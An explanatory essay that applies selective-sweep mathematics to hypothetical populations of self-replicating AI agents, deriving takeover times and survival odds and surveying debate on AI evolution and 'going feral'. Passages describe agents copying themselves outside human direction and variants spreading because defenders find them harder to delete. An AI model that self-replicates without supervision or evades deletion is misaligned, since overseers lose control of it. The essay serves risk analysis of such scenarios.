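# How long a faster-copying variant takes to take over a population of self-replicating AI agents

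## Variants, generations and growth advantage in a copying population

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a command line or a web browser. A self-replicating agent can also start working copies of itself, and the copies can do the same. If one copy has a slight difference that it passes on and that leads it to leave a few more copies than the rest, its descendants make up a growing share of the population, slowly at first and then quickly, until they have replaced nearly all the others. Biologists call this a selective sweep. As a rule of thumb, it takes roughly (2/s) ln N generations, where s measures the advantage and N is the size of the population. Nobody has measured a sweep among AI agents, so any estimate of how long one takes is calculated from assumed values.

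In a hypothetical population, 10,000 agents share a fixed supply of computing power that can run only that many. Copies replace agents that stop, so each agent leaves one surviving copy on average. Then one agent changes, perhaps by gaining a line in its instructions that makes it try again when a copy fails to start. Its copies inherit the line, and agents with it leave an average of 1.1 surviving copies for every one that an ordinary agent leaves.

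Leaving luck aside, ten generations later there are two or three faster-copying agents. After fifty generations there are about 116, just over 1 percent of the population, and an observer could easily overlook them. They become the majority in generation 97. By then the ordinary agents leave only about 0.95 surviving copies each, even though they haven't changed, because the faster copiers' extra copies occupy machines that ordinary copies would otherwise have used.

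The agents with the extra line form a variant, a set of agents that share an inherited difference. The ordinary agents are the resident type, the version that makes up nearly all the population when the variant appears. This variant is replication-favoring because its difference raises the number of surviving copies. Its takeover time runs from the first variant copy until only one resident copy remains.

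### Three conditions for natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies to AI. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble the ones they came from (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls "retention"), and different types must multiply at different rates. These conditions don't require DNA, or even life, but all three must hold. If copies did not inherit the retry instruction, the one agent that had it would still leave its extra tenth of a copy, but the change would disappear with that agent.

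An AI agent could pass on its model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. It could also pass on the code around the model, its starting instructions, and any stored notes or memories. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, compared several of these routes and concluded that a model that only copies its weight file replicates but cannot evolve, because every copy is identical. This is true of the weights alone, but agents with identical weights can still carry different instructions or memories. A takeover needs only one useful difference to have arisen, and exact copying then helps the variant because none of its descendants lose the change.

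Hintze also tested inheritance where copying is inexact. Small language models, of about a million parameters, wrote a text "genome", a program that trains the next model to write the same text. Over three generations of one lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and none of the altered ones worked. Hintze then padded the genome with comments, which the computer ignores. In one offspring the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and the offspring still worked. All 20 of its offspring carried the misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. The result is modest and comes from a sealed test environment, but it shows language models passing on an accidental change in text through two further generations.

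Hintze counts only offspring that can themselves reproduce. The same rule must apply to "surviving copies" here, because a copy that starts up and crashes, or that runs but cannot copy itself, adds nothing to a takeover.

Learning within one agent is different from evolution in the population. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, treats the training of a single model as development, like an organism growing up, and says that evolution happens in the collection of whole trained models that people copy, modify or abandon. An agent that learns a useful trick during its working life therefore changes the population only if its copies inherit the trick. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call such inheritance Lamarckian evolution. In their plain Darwinian case, inherited behavior stays fixed and selection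 can only spread individuals that already behave well, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long when those individuals start out rare. The basic takeover calculation describes this Darwinian case.

A faster-copying variant can spread without any agent wanting offspring. A programmer may have added the retry instruction to make a routine job more reliable. AIs, in Hendrycks's words, "need not intend to maximize their fitness". The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, disagrees with Hendrycks about much else but makes the same point with a moth whose wing pattern deceives predators. The moth doesn't know what the pattern does, and the genes behind it have no intentions but spread because of their effect on replication.

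### Breeding and running wild

Researchers disagree about whether AI evolution resembles natural selection. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between militaries already satisfies the three conditions, since the best-performing systems get copied and imitated, and that the winners will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that the conditions can hold but reject the conclusion. Dogs satisfy the conditions too, yet most are meek because breeders decide which ones reproduce. On this view, AI systems remain domesticated as long as people decide which of them to copy, release and retire. Domesticated systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that breeders of complex AI can test only its outward behavior,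 which may conceal rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that animal breeders worked that way for millennia. All of them agree that it would be dangerous for AI systems to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral".

The argument is mostly about which traits will win, while the takeover time depends on who or what sets the copying rates. If a company runs 10 percent more copies of one version than of another, the favored version's share grows by the same arithmetic. But the company can also move every customer to the new version overnight, and later move them all back. The advantage is then a management decision, and the replacement time depends little on s or N. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) includes this kind of human control in a model where AIs design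 their successors and people decide how much computing power each successor gets.

Nobody makes that allocation for agents outside human direction. The number of copies such an agent leaves depends on what it has inherited and on the machines it can reach, and a difference in copying rate can persist for many generations. The calculation would apply most directly to these agents.

It could fail even there. Boudry and Friederich think it plausible that sufficiently intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution. A group of agents that agreed to rewrite all its members could replace itself about as fast as it could send the files. Boudry and Friederich also point out that improvements may pass sideways between lineages. A resident agent that adopts the variant's instructions joins the variant without being a copy of any variant agent, so the variant spreads faster than copying alone would allow.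 The border between the two regimes is also hard to find in practice. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between human-controlled breeding and an open ecosystem will be hard to govern until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

### Generations, population size and odds

A generation is the average time in which an agent's copies replace it. A takeover time counted in generations must be converted into hours or days to be useful in practice. Two hundred generations last a little over eight days if each takes an hour, but almost four years if each takes a week. Hendrycks stresses that evolution depends on the number of generations, not on absolute time, and suggests that several AI generations might one day pass within minutes. That may be possible, but the time an agent needs to copy a file is not its generation time.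 If agents try to copy themselves every hour but most attempts fail because no machine is free, or if agents keep running for weeks after copying themselves, a generation is much longer than an hour.

The population size N is the number of agents able to make copies, so a weight file sitting unused on a disk does not count. Genetics textbooks often write 2N in their formulas because animals and many plants carry two copies of each gene. When applied to agents, these formulas need N instead.

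The variant's frequency, x, is its share of the population. Its odds are x/(1−x), the number of variant agents per resident agent. In a population of 10,000 with one variant agent, the variant's frequency is 0.0001 and its odds are 1 to 9,999. The odds reach 1 when the variant makes up half the population, and 9,999 when only one resident agent remains. Odds are simpler to work with than frequency because they grow by the same factor in every generation as long as the advantage stays the same, while frequency rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

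### Measuring the advantage

Let 100 resident agents leave 100 surviving copies in one generation, and let 100 variant agents leave 110. The selection coefficient s is the relative difference:

s = 110/100 − 1 = 0.10

The variant leaves 1+s surviving copies for each one that the resident type leaves. Only copies that keep the inherited difference count in full. If the variant left 110 copies for every 100 the resident left, and 5 percent of the 110 lost the difference, the count would fall to 104.5 and more than half the advantage would be gone.

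The log advantage r expresses the same thing as a difference between exponential growth rates:

r = ln(1+s) = ln 1.10 ≈ 0.095 per generation

The values of s and r are nearly equal for small advantages but differ for large ones. For example, a variant that leaves twice as many copies has s = 1 but r ≈ 0.69.

The reason to have r at all is that growth rates subtract neatly. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, a study of competing cell lines, gives the short derivation. If two types grow exponentially and do not interact, each one's numbers are its starting numbers multiplied by e raised to its growth rate times the elapsed time t. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

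ln(odds at time t) = ln(odds at the start) + (variant's growth rate − resident's growth rate) × t

So the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with slope r. This suggests a way to measure r without watching any single agent reproduce. *Distribution of fitness effects of cross-species transformation* describes doing this for bacteria by counting both types at two times, taking the logarithm of the factor by which their ratio changed, dividing by the elapsed time and multiplying by the generation time. If an agent variant's odds rose from 0.10 to 0.15 in 48 hours and a generation lasted 12 hours, r would be ln(1.5) × 12/48, or about 0.10 per generation.

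Biologists do not all use these symbols the same way (both of those papers write s for what is called r here), and the differences are large enough to make a comparison misleading. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, warns against treating a ratio of growth rates as relative fitness. If the resident type doubles every hour and the variant's growth rate is 10 percent higher, then in one hour one resident agent becomes two and one variant agent becomes 2 to the power 1.1, or about 2.14. The ratio of the two is about 1.07, so s is about 0.07. Using 0.10 for s would predict a considerably faster takeover than the real one.

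### Growing and shrinking populations

The opening example fixes the supply of computing power to simplify the arithmetic, but the variant can gain share without that limit. The next three cases each start with 9,000 resident agents and 1,000 variant agents and cover one generation with s = 0.10, under different conditions.

| Population | Copies per resident agent | Copies per variant agent | Resident agents afterwards | Variant agents afterwards | Variant share |
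|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.99 | 1.089 | 8,911 | 1,089 | 10.9% |
| Doubling | 2.00 | 2.20 | 18,000 | 2,200 | 10.9% |
| Halving | 0.50 | 0.55 | 4,500 | 550 | 10.9% |

The totals differ by a factor of four, but the variant's share is the same, because anything that multiplies or divides both types equally cancels out of the odds. Harris likewise separates abundance, which may rise or fall with outside resources, from frequency, which in the standard model depends only on relative fitness and mutation. A variant can therefore take over a population of agents at the same rate per generation whether the population is spreading across the internet or dying out. Shrinkage does matter when few agents are left, because chance differences in which agents leave copies can then shift the frequency a good deal. Biologists call this drift.

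The variant in the halving population does not need to copy itself faster than the resident type. Suppose neither type is growing, and defenders delete half of the resident agents in each generation but only 45 percent of the variant agents, because the variant is slightly harder to find. Out of every 100 agents of each type, 50 residents and 55 variants survive, so s is again 0.10. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts this point from his opponents and compares it to antibiotics, because an incomplete attempt to eliminate self-copying agents selects for those that are good at evading it.

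## Deriving the (2/s) ln N takeover time

The takeover time depends on the odds at the start, the odds at the end and how fast the odds grow. With a constant advantage, the algebra takes a few lines, whether agents copy themselves in step or at any moment. Both versions ignore chance and assume that every agent leaves exactly the average number of copies for its type, even if that number is a fraction. In reality, chance can easily wipe out a variant's first copy.

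### Counting generation by generation

When the variant's share of the population is x, the two types contribute to the next generation in the proportions x(1+s) and 1−x, which add up to 1+sx. Dividing each contribution by the total gives the new shares:

variant's new share = x(1+s) / (1+sx)

resident's new share = (1−x) / (1+sx)

The denominator is a nuisance because it changes in every generation as x rises. ICTS's *Selection Notes 2*, a handout for a population genetics course, removes it by dividing one equation by the other. What remains is

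new odds = (1+s) × old odds

After t generations the odds have grown by a factor of (1+s)^t. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

t = [ln(odds at the end) − ln(odds at the start)] / ln(1+s)

This log-odds method works between any two frequencies. If a variant with s = 0.05 already makes up 2 percent of a population, its odds are 1 to 49. It takes ln(49)/ln(1.05), or about 80 generations, to reach one half, and about another 80 to reach 98 percent.

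Over a full takeover, from one variant agent to one remaining resident, the odds rise from 1/(N−1) to N−1. The logarithms of these odds are −ln(N−1) and +ln(N−1), which lie 2 ln(N−1) apart. The takeover time is therefore

t = 2 ln(N−1) / ln(1+s)

Park, Simon and Krug (2009), in *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations*, derive the same expression and simplify it to (2/s) ln N, since N−1 is approximately N in a large population and ln(1+s) is approximately s when the advantage is small.

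The calculation stops at one remaining resident agent because the number of residents it gives never reaches zero. Repeatedly multiplying the odds by 1.1 makes them very large but never infinite, so the number would keep shrinking to a thousandth of an agent, then a millionth.

### The same result in continuous time

Real agents would probably not all copy themselves at the same moment. Let the number of resident agents grow at some rate g, which may be zero or negative, and let the number of variant agents grow at g+r. The population as a whole then grows at g+rx, since a share x of it grows faster by r. The variant beats this average by r(1−x), and its share grows accordingly:

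dx/dt = r x(1−x)

This is the logistic equation. Growth is slow while x is small because few variant agents are making copies, and slow again when 1−x is small because few residents are left to displace. The share rises fastest at x = 1/2, by r/4 per generation.

To solve the equation, collect everything that involves x on one side:

dx / [x(1−x)] = r dt

The fraction 1/[x(1−x)] equals 1/x + 1/(1−x), and the integral of that sum is ln x − ln(1−x), which is the logarithm of the odds. With x₀ as the starting share, the result is

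ln[x/(1−x)] = ln[x₀/(1−x₀)] + rt

So the log odds rise in a straight line with slope r, just as they do when the two types simply grow exponentially side by side. Solving for x turns the straight line into the S-shaped curve:

x(t) = 1 / [1 + ((1−x₀)/x₀) e^(−rt)]

If the odds start at 1/(N−1) and end at N−1, the takeover time is (2/r) ln(N−1). This equals the discrete result because r = ln(1+s), which makes e^(rt) equal to (1+s)^t. The smooth curve therefore passes through every point of the generation-by-generation calculation.

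*Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (Boenkost, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) uses s in place of r in the logistic equation, as many population geneticists do.

### Ten thousand agents with a 10 percent advantage

Take the population of 10,000 agents in which one agent acquires a retry instruction worth s = 0.10. The natural logarithm of 9,999 is 9.2102, so the log odds must climb from −9.2102 to +9.2102, a distance of 18.42. Dividing by s gives the approximate answer:

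18.42 / 0.10 ≈ 184 generations

Dividing by ln(1.10), which is 0.0953, gives the exact one:

18.42 / 0.0953 ≈ 193 generations

The approximation always underestimates the takeover time, because s is always larger than ln(1+s). The shortfall is close to ln N generations whatever the advantage, or about nine in this population. At s = 0.01 the error is negligible, since the approximation gives 1,842 generations and the exact answer is 1,851. But a variant that leaves twice as many copies as the resident type (s = 1) takes about 27 generations, and the approximation gives only 18.

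The same method divides the takeover into stages.

| Stage | Odds grow by a factor of | Generations, dividing by s | Generations, dividing by ln(1+s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variant agent to 1% | 101 | 46 | 48 |
| 1% to 99% | 9,801 | 92 | 96 |
| 99% to one resident agent | 101 | 46 | 48 |
| Whole takeover | about 100 million | 184 | 193 |

By the approximation, the variant has fewer than 100 agents for the first 46 generations. Over the next 92, it grows from 100 agents to 9,900. Over the last 46, the number of residents falls from 100 to one.

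That last stage is long, even though 9,900 variant agents are competing against only 100 residents, because the variant agents are by then competing almost entirely with each other. Each variant agent leaves about 1.099 surviving copies when the variant has a 1 percent share, 1.048 at 50 percent, and only 1.0009 at 99 percent. The resident agents are by then doing worse than ever, with about 0.91 copies each, but at a loss of 9 percent per generation, it still takes many generations for 100 agents to fall to one.

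### Where the factor of two comes from

A variant that starts as one agent in a population of 10,000 and initially grows by 10 percent per generation makes up only half the population by generation 97. If it kept growing at 10 percent, it would fill the population by then, because 1.1^t = 10,000 gives t = ln N / ln(1+s), or 97 generations. Its growth slows as it spreads, so the takeover takes about twice as long.

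From then on it is easier to follow the resident type, which falls from 5,000 agents to one. Near the end it shrinks by a factor of 1.1 per generation, just as the variant grew by a factor of 1.1 near the beginning, and the decline takes as long as the rise did. Park and colleagues show that the variant's share t generations after the start exactly equals the resident's share t generations before the end. Summed over all generations of the takeover, there are therefore as many resident agents as variant agents, roughly 970,000 of each in the population of 10,000.

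The symmetry is clearest on a logarithmic chart of the number of agents of whichever type is rarer. The line climbs steadily from one agent to half the population, then falls at the same rate. Boenkost and colleagues call this shape a tent. They also support the 2 in the formula mathematically for populations in which luck plays a part. If s stays fixed while N grows without limit, and the variant does not die out, the ratio of the takeover time to (2/s) ln N approaches 1.

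### What the answer is sensitive to

The takeover time depends far more on the advantage s than on the population size N. For 10,000 agents, halving s from 0.10 to 0.05 doubles the approximate time from 184 generations to 368. Making the population ten times larger adds only 2 ln(10)/s ≈ 4.6/s generations, or about 46 at s = 0.10. At that advantage, takeover takes about 230 generations in a population of 100,000 and about 276 in a population of one million.

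Doubling the takeover time by changing N alone requires squaring N, because ln N² = 2 ln N. Overestimating the advantage s by a factor of two halves the calculated time, as does mistaking a hundred million agents for ten thousand. A rough count of the population is therefore enough for a useful estimate, provided that someone can measure s.

A larger population lengthens the takeover only while one of the two types is below 1 percent. Going from 1 percent to 99 percent takes about 9.2/s generations whatever N is, so at s = 0.10 it takes 92 generations among either ten thousand agents or ten billion. The variant spends a quarter of the takeover below 1 percent with ten thousand agents, and a third with a million. An observer who notices variants only at 1 percent would therefore miss a larger share of the process in a larger population, but would still have about 46 generations before the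 variant became the majority.

The end point makes a bigger difference than most plausible errors in N:

- To 50 percent, the time is ln(N−1)/r, which for the 10,000 agents is about 92 generations by the approximation and 97 exactly.
- To 99 percent, it is [ln(N−1) + 4.6]/r, or about 138 and 145.
- To one remaining resident agent, it is 2 ln(N−1)/r, or about 184 and 193.

Half the takeover time, (1/s) ln N, is the relevant figure for when most agents will belong to the faster-copying variant. The full (2/s) ln N is relevant only for when the resident type will be nearly extinct, and the last few dozen residents often matter little in practice.

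In a growing population, the resident type may never come close to extinction. Suppose each resident agent leaves 1.02 surviving copies and each variant agent leaves 1.122, so that s is still 0.10. The variant's share follows the same curve as before and reaches 99 percent in generation 145. But by then the number of resident agents has risen from 9,999 to about 177,000, and it keeps rising. The end point of a takeover in such a population therefore has to be a share, such as 99 percent, rather than "one remaining resident".

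### From Haldane to selective sweeps

The odds calculation is about a century old. In *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, Haldane (1924) wanted to find out whether natural selection works fast enough to explain evolution. He wrote that selection had to be shown capable of changing a species at a rate that would account for the changes that had actually happened.

Haldane, a British biologist, began with the simplest case, in which offspring do not mix the inheritance of two parents. This covers asexual organisms and also separate species that "compete for the same means of support", which describes two types of agent on the same machines reasonably well. Haldane used k to measure the disadvantage of the less favored type, so that for every survivor of the favored type, 1−k of the other survive. The ratio of the favored type to the other is therefore divided by 1−k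 in each generation, which is the same as multiplying it by 1+s, where 1+s = 1/(1−k). From this Haldane derived the symmetrical S-curve and noted that, for weak selection, the time needed for any given change is inversely proportional to k.

Haldane's 1924 worked example uses k = 0.001. He found that the favored type needs 9,184 generations to go from 1 percent to 99 percent, and a computer calculation gives 9,186. This is the 9.2/s of the middle stage, which does not depend on N. Haldane made no assumption about population size and did not start the curve from a single individual.

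The paper's best-known application, to the peppered moth, uses a different formula. Haldane's lookup tables assume random mating and a dominant gene, meaning that one copy is enough to produce the trait. A dark form of the moth appeared in Manchester in 1848 and had replaced the pale form there some time before 1901. Assuming a rise from 1 percent to 99 percent in 50 yearly generations, Haldane calculated that at least three dark moths must have survived for every two pale ones. For the same dates, the formula for organisms without sex gives only about six for every five. Haldane's dark moths also become the majority after 13 generations, rather than the 25 given by that formula's symmetrical curve. The moth is therefore a poor guide to agents that copy themselves whole, although the section just before it in the paper fits them well.

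Population size entered the formula when geneticists started the curve from a single new mutation. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, studied what happens to the DNA near a gene that is taking over. Neighboring DNA spreads with the gene until sexual reproduction separates them, and a fast takeover leaves little time for this separation. Their equation for organisms with one copy of each gene is the discrete solution derived above, written in terms of frequencies instead of odds. Their estimate of how much of the neighboring variation survives contains (1/s) ln N, the length of the first half of the takeover. They also warned that the equation is inaccurate when either type is very rare, because chance then matters, and that successful mutations tend to rise faster at first than it predicts.

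Later researchers have kept the logistic curve and mostly debated how it treats the start and end of the takeover. *Selective sweeps for recessive alleles and for other modes of dominance* (2010) calls the logistic estimate of the time from the first copy to the last a "rough, but acceptable first approximation". *An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking* (2007) compares the logistic duration with the exact average duration in a model that includes chance, for populations of 1,000 and 10,000. The two are close when selection is strong and very different when it is weak. Among 10,000 agents, a 10 percent advantage is strong by this standard, but a 0.01 percent advantage is not.

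### Reading formulas written for animals

Most of this literature is about diploid organisms, which have two copies of each gene, so its formulas have 2N where a formula for agents needs N. A new mutation in a diploid population starts at a frequency of 1/(2N), so *An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking* gives the logistic takeover time as 2 ln(2N−1)/s. For 10,000 animals and s = 0.10, that is about 198 generations. *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* (Stephan, 2025) also gives 198 generations with s = 0.10, but for 20,000 organisms with one copy of each gene. The results agree because both populations contain 20,000 copies of each gene.

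Forgetting to replace 2N with N therefore adds only about 1.4/s generations, or 14 in the example. Misreading s can cause a much larger error. For fruit flies, Stephan uses a takeover time of (4/s) ln(2Ns). The extra s inside the logarithm allows for chance. The 4 replaces the 2 because s in such formulas is the advantage of a fly with two copies of the favored gene. Nearly all carriers at first have only one copy, which gives half that advantage. For 10,000 agents and s = 0.10, this formula gives 304 generations, well over the correct figure.

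The takeover time for recessive genes, which have no effect unless an animal carries two copies, departs even further from the simple result. According to *Selective sweeps for recessive alleles and for other modes of dominance*, its leading term grows with the square root of N rather than the logarithm, and the formula gives about 770 generations for the same N and s. An agent that inherits one set of instructions from one parent has no second copy to mask a variant, so the variant's advantage takes effect at once.

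## How chance in small numbers changes the takeover time

Each agent leaves a whole number of copies, possibly zero, even when the average is 1.1, so a variant that begins as a single agent can vanish within a generation. Most variants with a small advantage disappear early. The few that survive take over sooner than the deterministic curve predicts, by about 20 generations on average in a population of 10,000 agents when s = 0.10.

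### Why most new variants disappear

Population geneticists usually add chance with the Wright–Fisher model. The population has N places, and in each generation every place goes to a copy of an agent picked at random from the previous generation. Any given variant agent is 1+s times as likely to be picked as any given resident. While the variant is rare, the number of copies that one variant agent leaves closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1+s, which is the usual distribution for how many events occur when there are many independent chances, each unlikely to produce one.

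A variant with a 10 percent advantage leaves 1.1 copies on average, so its chance of leaving none and dying out in the first generation is e^(−1.1), or 33 percent. The advantage offers little protection, since a resident agent leaves no copies 37 percent of the time. The survivors mostly leave one or two copies, and each copy runs the same risk. After three generations 56 percent of such variants have died out, and after ten generations 75 percent. The losses then slow down, because the surviving lines usually have enough members to continue even if some leave no copies.

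Haldane calculated the eventual survival probability in 1927. Krukov and de Koning (2019), in *Haldane's Probability of Mutant Survival is Not the Probability of Allele Establishment*, set out the derivation, which treats the variant's descendants as a branching process, a family tree in which every member reproduces independently. Let P be the probability that the line from one variant agent never dies out. The line dies out only if every one of the agent's copies founds a line that dies out, which has probability (1−P)^i if there are i copies. Averaging over the Poisson distribution of i gives

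1 − P = e^(−(1+s)P)

Taking logarithms, expanding −ln(1−P) as P + P²/2 + P³/3 + … and dividing by P turns this into

s = P/2 + P²/3 + P³/4 + …

When s is small, P is small too and only the first term matters, so P ≈ 2s, and so about 98 in every 100 variants with a 1 percent advantage disappear. As long as the population is large, such a variant is as likely to vanish among a million agents as among 10,000, because its fate depends on what happens while it is still rare.

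The approximation gets worse as the advantage grows:

| Advantage s | Approximation 2s | Exact survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

When a variant leaves twice as many copies as the resident type (s = 1), the formula 2s gives an impossible probability of 2. Such a variant still fails one time in five, mostly because it has a 14 percent chance of leaving no copies in the first generation. Barrett, M'Gonigle and Otto (2006), in *The Distribution of Beneficial Mutant Effects Under Strong Selection*, tested these curves against Wright–Fisher simulations of a million individuals. They rejected 2s as unrealistically high for strong advantages and instead used 1 − e^(−2s), which is easier to work with than the exact equation and gives 0.86 at s = 1.

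### How many copies make a variant safe

A variant is established once it has enough copies that chance is unlikely to eliminate it, but biologists define this threshold differently. Haldane set it at the number of copies that gives the variant even odds of survival, which is ln(2)/(2s) when s is small. That is three or four agents for s = 0.10 and 35 for s = 0.01. Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, set it at around 1/s copies, or 10 and 100 agents for the same values of s.

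While the variant is rare, each agent's line of descendants survives or dies out independently. If each line survives with probability P, the lines of n agents all die out with probability (1−P)^n. At 1/s copies, the variant still has about a 14 percent chance of dying out. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes 24 agents when s = 0.10 and about 230 when s = 0.01.

Many papers call 2s the probability of establishment, but Krukov and de Koning object that it is really the probability of taking over. Under Haldane's definition, a variant is established once it is as likely to take over as to die out, so the probability of establishment is 4s, twice the probability of taking over. About 4 percent of variants with a 1 percent advantage therefore reach 35 agents, and about 2 percent take over. An observer who counted 35 such agents would learn very little about whether a takeover had begun.

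### Why the survivors start fast

The deterministic curve gives 2.6 variant agents after ten generations at s = 0.10. This is the correct average over all variants, including the extinct ones. But 75 percent of variants have no agents left by then, so the remaining 25 percent must average about 10.4 agents.

Growing from one agent to 10.4 in ten generations requires growth of 26 percent per generation, although the real advantage is 10 percent. The surviving lines are no better at copying than the extinct ones were. They happened to leave extra copies early, and the average no longer includes the lines that died out. *Dynamics of linear branching processes*, a chapter of course notes, points out that measuring a surviving variant's advantage from this early growth would give a figure much larger than s. An investigator who reconstructed the first days of a successful agent variant from old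 logs could easily make this mistake.

The head start soon becomes a constant factor. Averaged over all variants, the number of agents after t generations is about e^(st). If only a share 2s of the variants survive, the survivors must average e^(st)/(2s), as though each had started with 1/(2s) agents and grown at the ordinary rate. That is five agents instead of one for s = 0.10, and 50 for s = 0.01. Boenkost and colleagues note that counting only the survivors makes the early phase considerably shorter than the naive estimate of (1/s) ln N.

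### The corrected mean

Not every survivor gets the same head start. The course notes represent the difference by a random number ν (the Greek letter nu), which multiplies the average head start and stays fixed once the variant is well past 1/s copies. From then on luck averages out and the odds grow as they do in the deterministic calculation:

odds = ν e^(st) / (2Ns)

The values of ν follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small values are common and very large ones rare. The variant makes up half the population when the odds reach 1, which happens after

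(1/s) [ln(2Ns) + ln(1/ν)] generations.

The average of ln(1/ν) over the exponential distribution is Euler's constant, about 0.577, so the first half of the takeover takes an average of (1/s)[ln(2Ns) + 0.577] generations.

The second half mirrors the first. Run backwards in time, the decline of the resident type looks like the rise of a successful variant. When only a handful of residents remain, bad luck tends to finish them off sooner than steady shrinkage would, and the average saving is the same as at the start. Adding the two halves gives

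mean takeover time ≈ (2/s) [ln(2Ns) + 0.577]

*Fixation probability and fixation time under strong recurrent mutation* (Pontz, Stana and Ram, 2023) gives this formula for Wright–Fisher populations with one copy of each gene per individual. The formula applies only to variants that take over, and it measures the time until the last resident agent disappears.

For 10,000 agents and s = 0.10, 2Ns is 2,000 and its natural logarithm is 7.60. Adding Euler's constant (0.58) and multiplying by 2/s, which is 20, gives a mean takeover time of 164 generations, compared with 184 when chance is left out. With s = 0.01 the difference is much larger, 1,175 generations compared with 1,842. Dividing by ln(1+s) instead of s, to allow roughly for discrete generations, raises the s = 0.10 figures to 172 and 193, so the gap stays about the same.

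The saving is (2/s)[ln(1/(2s)) − 0.577] generations, which does not depend on N. A successful variant with s = 0.10 saves about 21 generations whether it spreads among ten thousand agents or ten billion. The saving is therefore a smaller fraction of the takeover time in larger populations, so the ratio of the takeover time to (2/s) ln N can still approach 1. The saving also shrinks as s grows and reaches zero at s = 0.28. Above that, the formula gives a longer takeover time than the deterministic one, but its small-s approximations are unreliable in that range.

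Half of the saving comes early enough to matter to someone watching the population. At s = 0.10, a successful variant among 10,000 agents becomes the majority after 82 generations on average instead of 92, and reaches 99 percent after 128 instead of 138. The other half only shortens the time the last few residents take to disappear.

### One agent at a time

The Wright–Fisher model replaces the whole population at once. In the Moran model, one agent stops at a time and a copy of a randomly chosen agent takes its place. This looks more like a population of programs that start and stop independently. Durrett and Schweinsberg, in *Approximating Selective Sweeps*, give the variant its advantage by making a resident's attempt to replace a variant agent fail with probability s. A generation is N attempted replacements.

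While the variant is rare, each of its agents gains a copy at rate 1 and disappears at rate 1−s. The next event is therefore a loss with probability (1−s)/(2−s) and a gain with probability 1/(2−s). Let Q be the probability that the line dies out. After a gain there are two agents, and both lines must die out, so

Q = [(1−s) + Q²] / (2−s)

The relevant solution is Q = 1−s, so the survival probability is s, about half the Wright–Fisher value. For a finite population of N agents, *A coalescent model for the effect of advantageous mutations on the genealogy* gives the exact probability as s/[1 − (1−s)^N]. If the variant has a 10 percent advantage in a population of 10,000 agents, the denominator is practically 1 and the probability is still about s.

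A new variant is less likely to survive in the Moran model than with Poisson copying because the number of copies each agent makes varies more. Some Moran agents stop before copying themselves and others last long enough to make many copies, so the variance in the number of copies is about 2, compared with 1 for Poisson copying. For small s, the survival probability is roughly 2s divided by this variance. Because survival is rarer, the variants that do survive get a bigger head start, 1/s agents on average instead of 1/(2s), and the mean takeover time becomes (2/s)[ln(Ns) + 0.577].

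| 10,000 agents | s = 0.10 | s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, (2/s) ln N | 184 | 1,842 |
| Wright–Fisher mean | 164 | 1,175 |
| Moran mean | 150 | 1,036 |
| Standard deviation, either model | 18 | 181 |

The choice of model changes the takeover time by a modest 1.4/s generations, but it doubles or halves the chance that a given variant succeeds. The number of copies each agent makes could vary far more in reality than either model allows. Suppose only about one agent in a hundred finds a free server, and that agent starts a hundred copies on it. The average is still around one copy per agent, but the variance is close to 100, so a variant with a 10 percent advantage would survive only about 0.2 percent of the time.

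### The spread between takeovers

Two successful variants with the same advantage in populations of the same size can take noticeably different times. The luck in the first half comes from ν, and the logarithm of an exponentially distributed number has a variance of π²/6, or 1.64. The second half has its own independent luck, from the fate of the last residents, with the same variance. The two variances add up to 3.29. Taking the square root and dividing by s gives

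standard deviation ≈ 1.8/s generations

At s = 0.10, the spread in takeover time is 18 generations around a mean of 164. Bad luck delays a variant more than good luck speeds it up. Compared with a variant for which ν = 1, the unluckiest tenth of survivors reach the halfway point at least 22 generations late, while the luckiest tenth reach it at least 8 generations early. The unlucky variants stayed at a few agents for a long time before they started growing steadily.

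A larger population doesn't reduce this standard deviation, because chance matters only when one of the types is down to a few agents. Cuthbertson, Etheridge and Yu (2012), in *Fixation probability for competing selective sweeps*, note that the variance stays bounded as N grows. The mean grows only logarithmically, so the relative spread shrinks slowly. At s = 0.10, it falls from 11 percent of the mean among 10,000 agents to 7 percent among a million. Charlesworth (2020), in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, also found that the relative spread can be substantial in very large populations. At s = 0.10, a forecast of a single takeover therefore needs a range of several tens of generations, even if s and N are known exactly.

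### When luck outweighs the advantage

A variant with copying advantage s is reasonably safe from dying out by chance once it has around 1/s agents. If s = 1/N (Ns = 1), that number is the whole population, so the variant's fate depends on chance throughout. This applies to an advantage of 0.01 percent among 10,000 agents and to an advantage of 1 percent among 100.

The corrected formula breaks down when Ns is small because its derivation assumes a long middle stretch, in which the variant is numerous enough to grow steadily but still rare enough to grow exponentially, and no such stretch exists. For 10,000 agents and s = 0.0001, the formula gives about 25,000 generations, and once Ns drops below 0.28, it gives a negative time.

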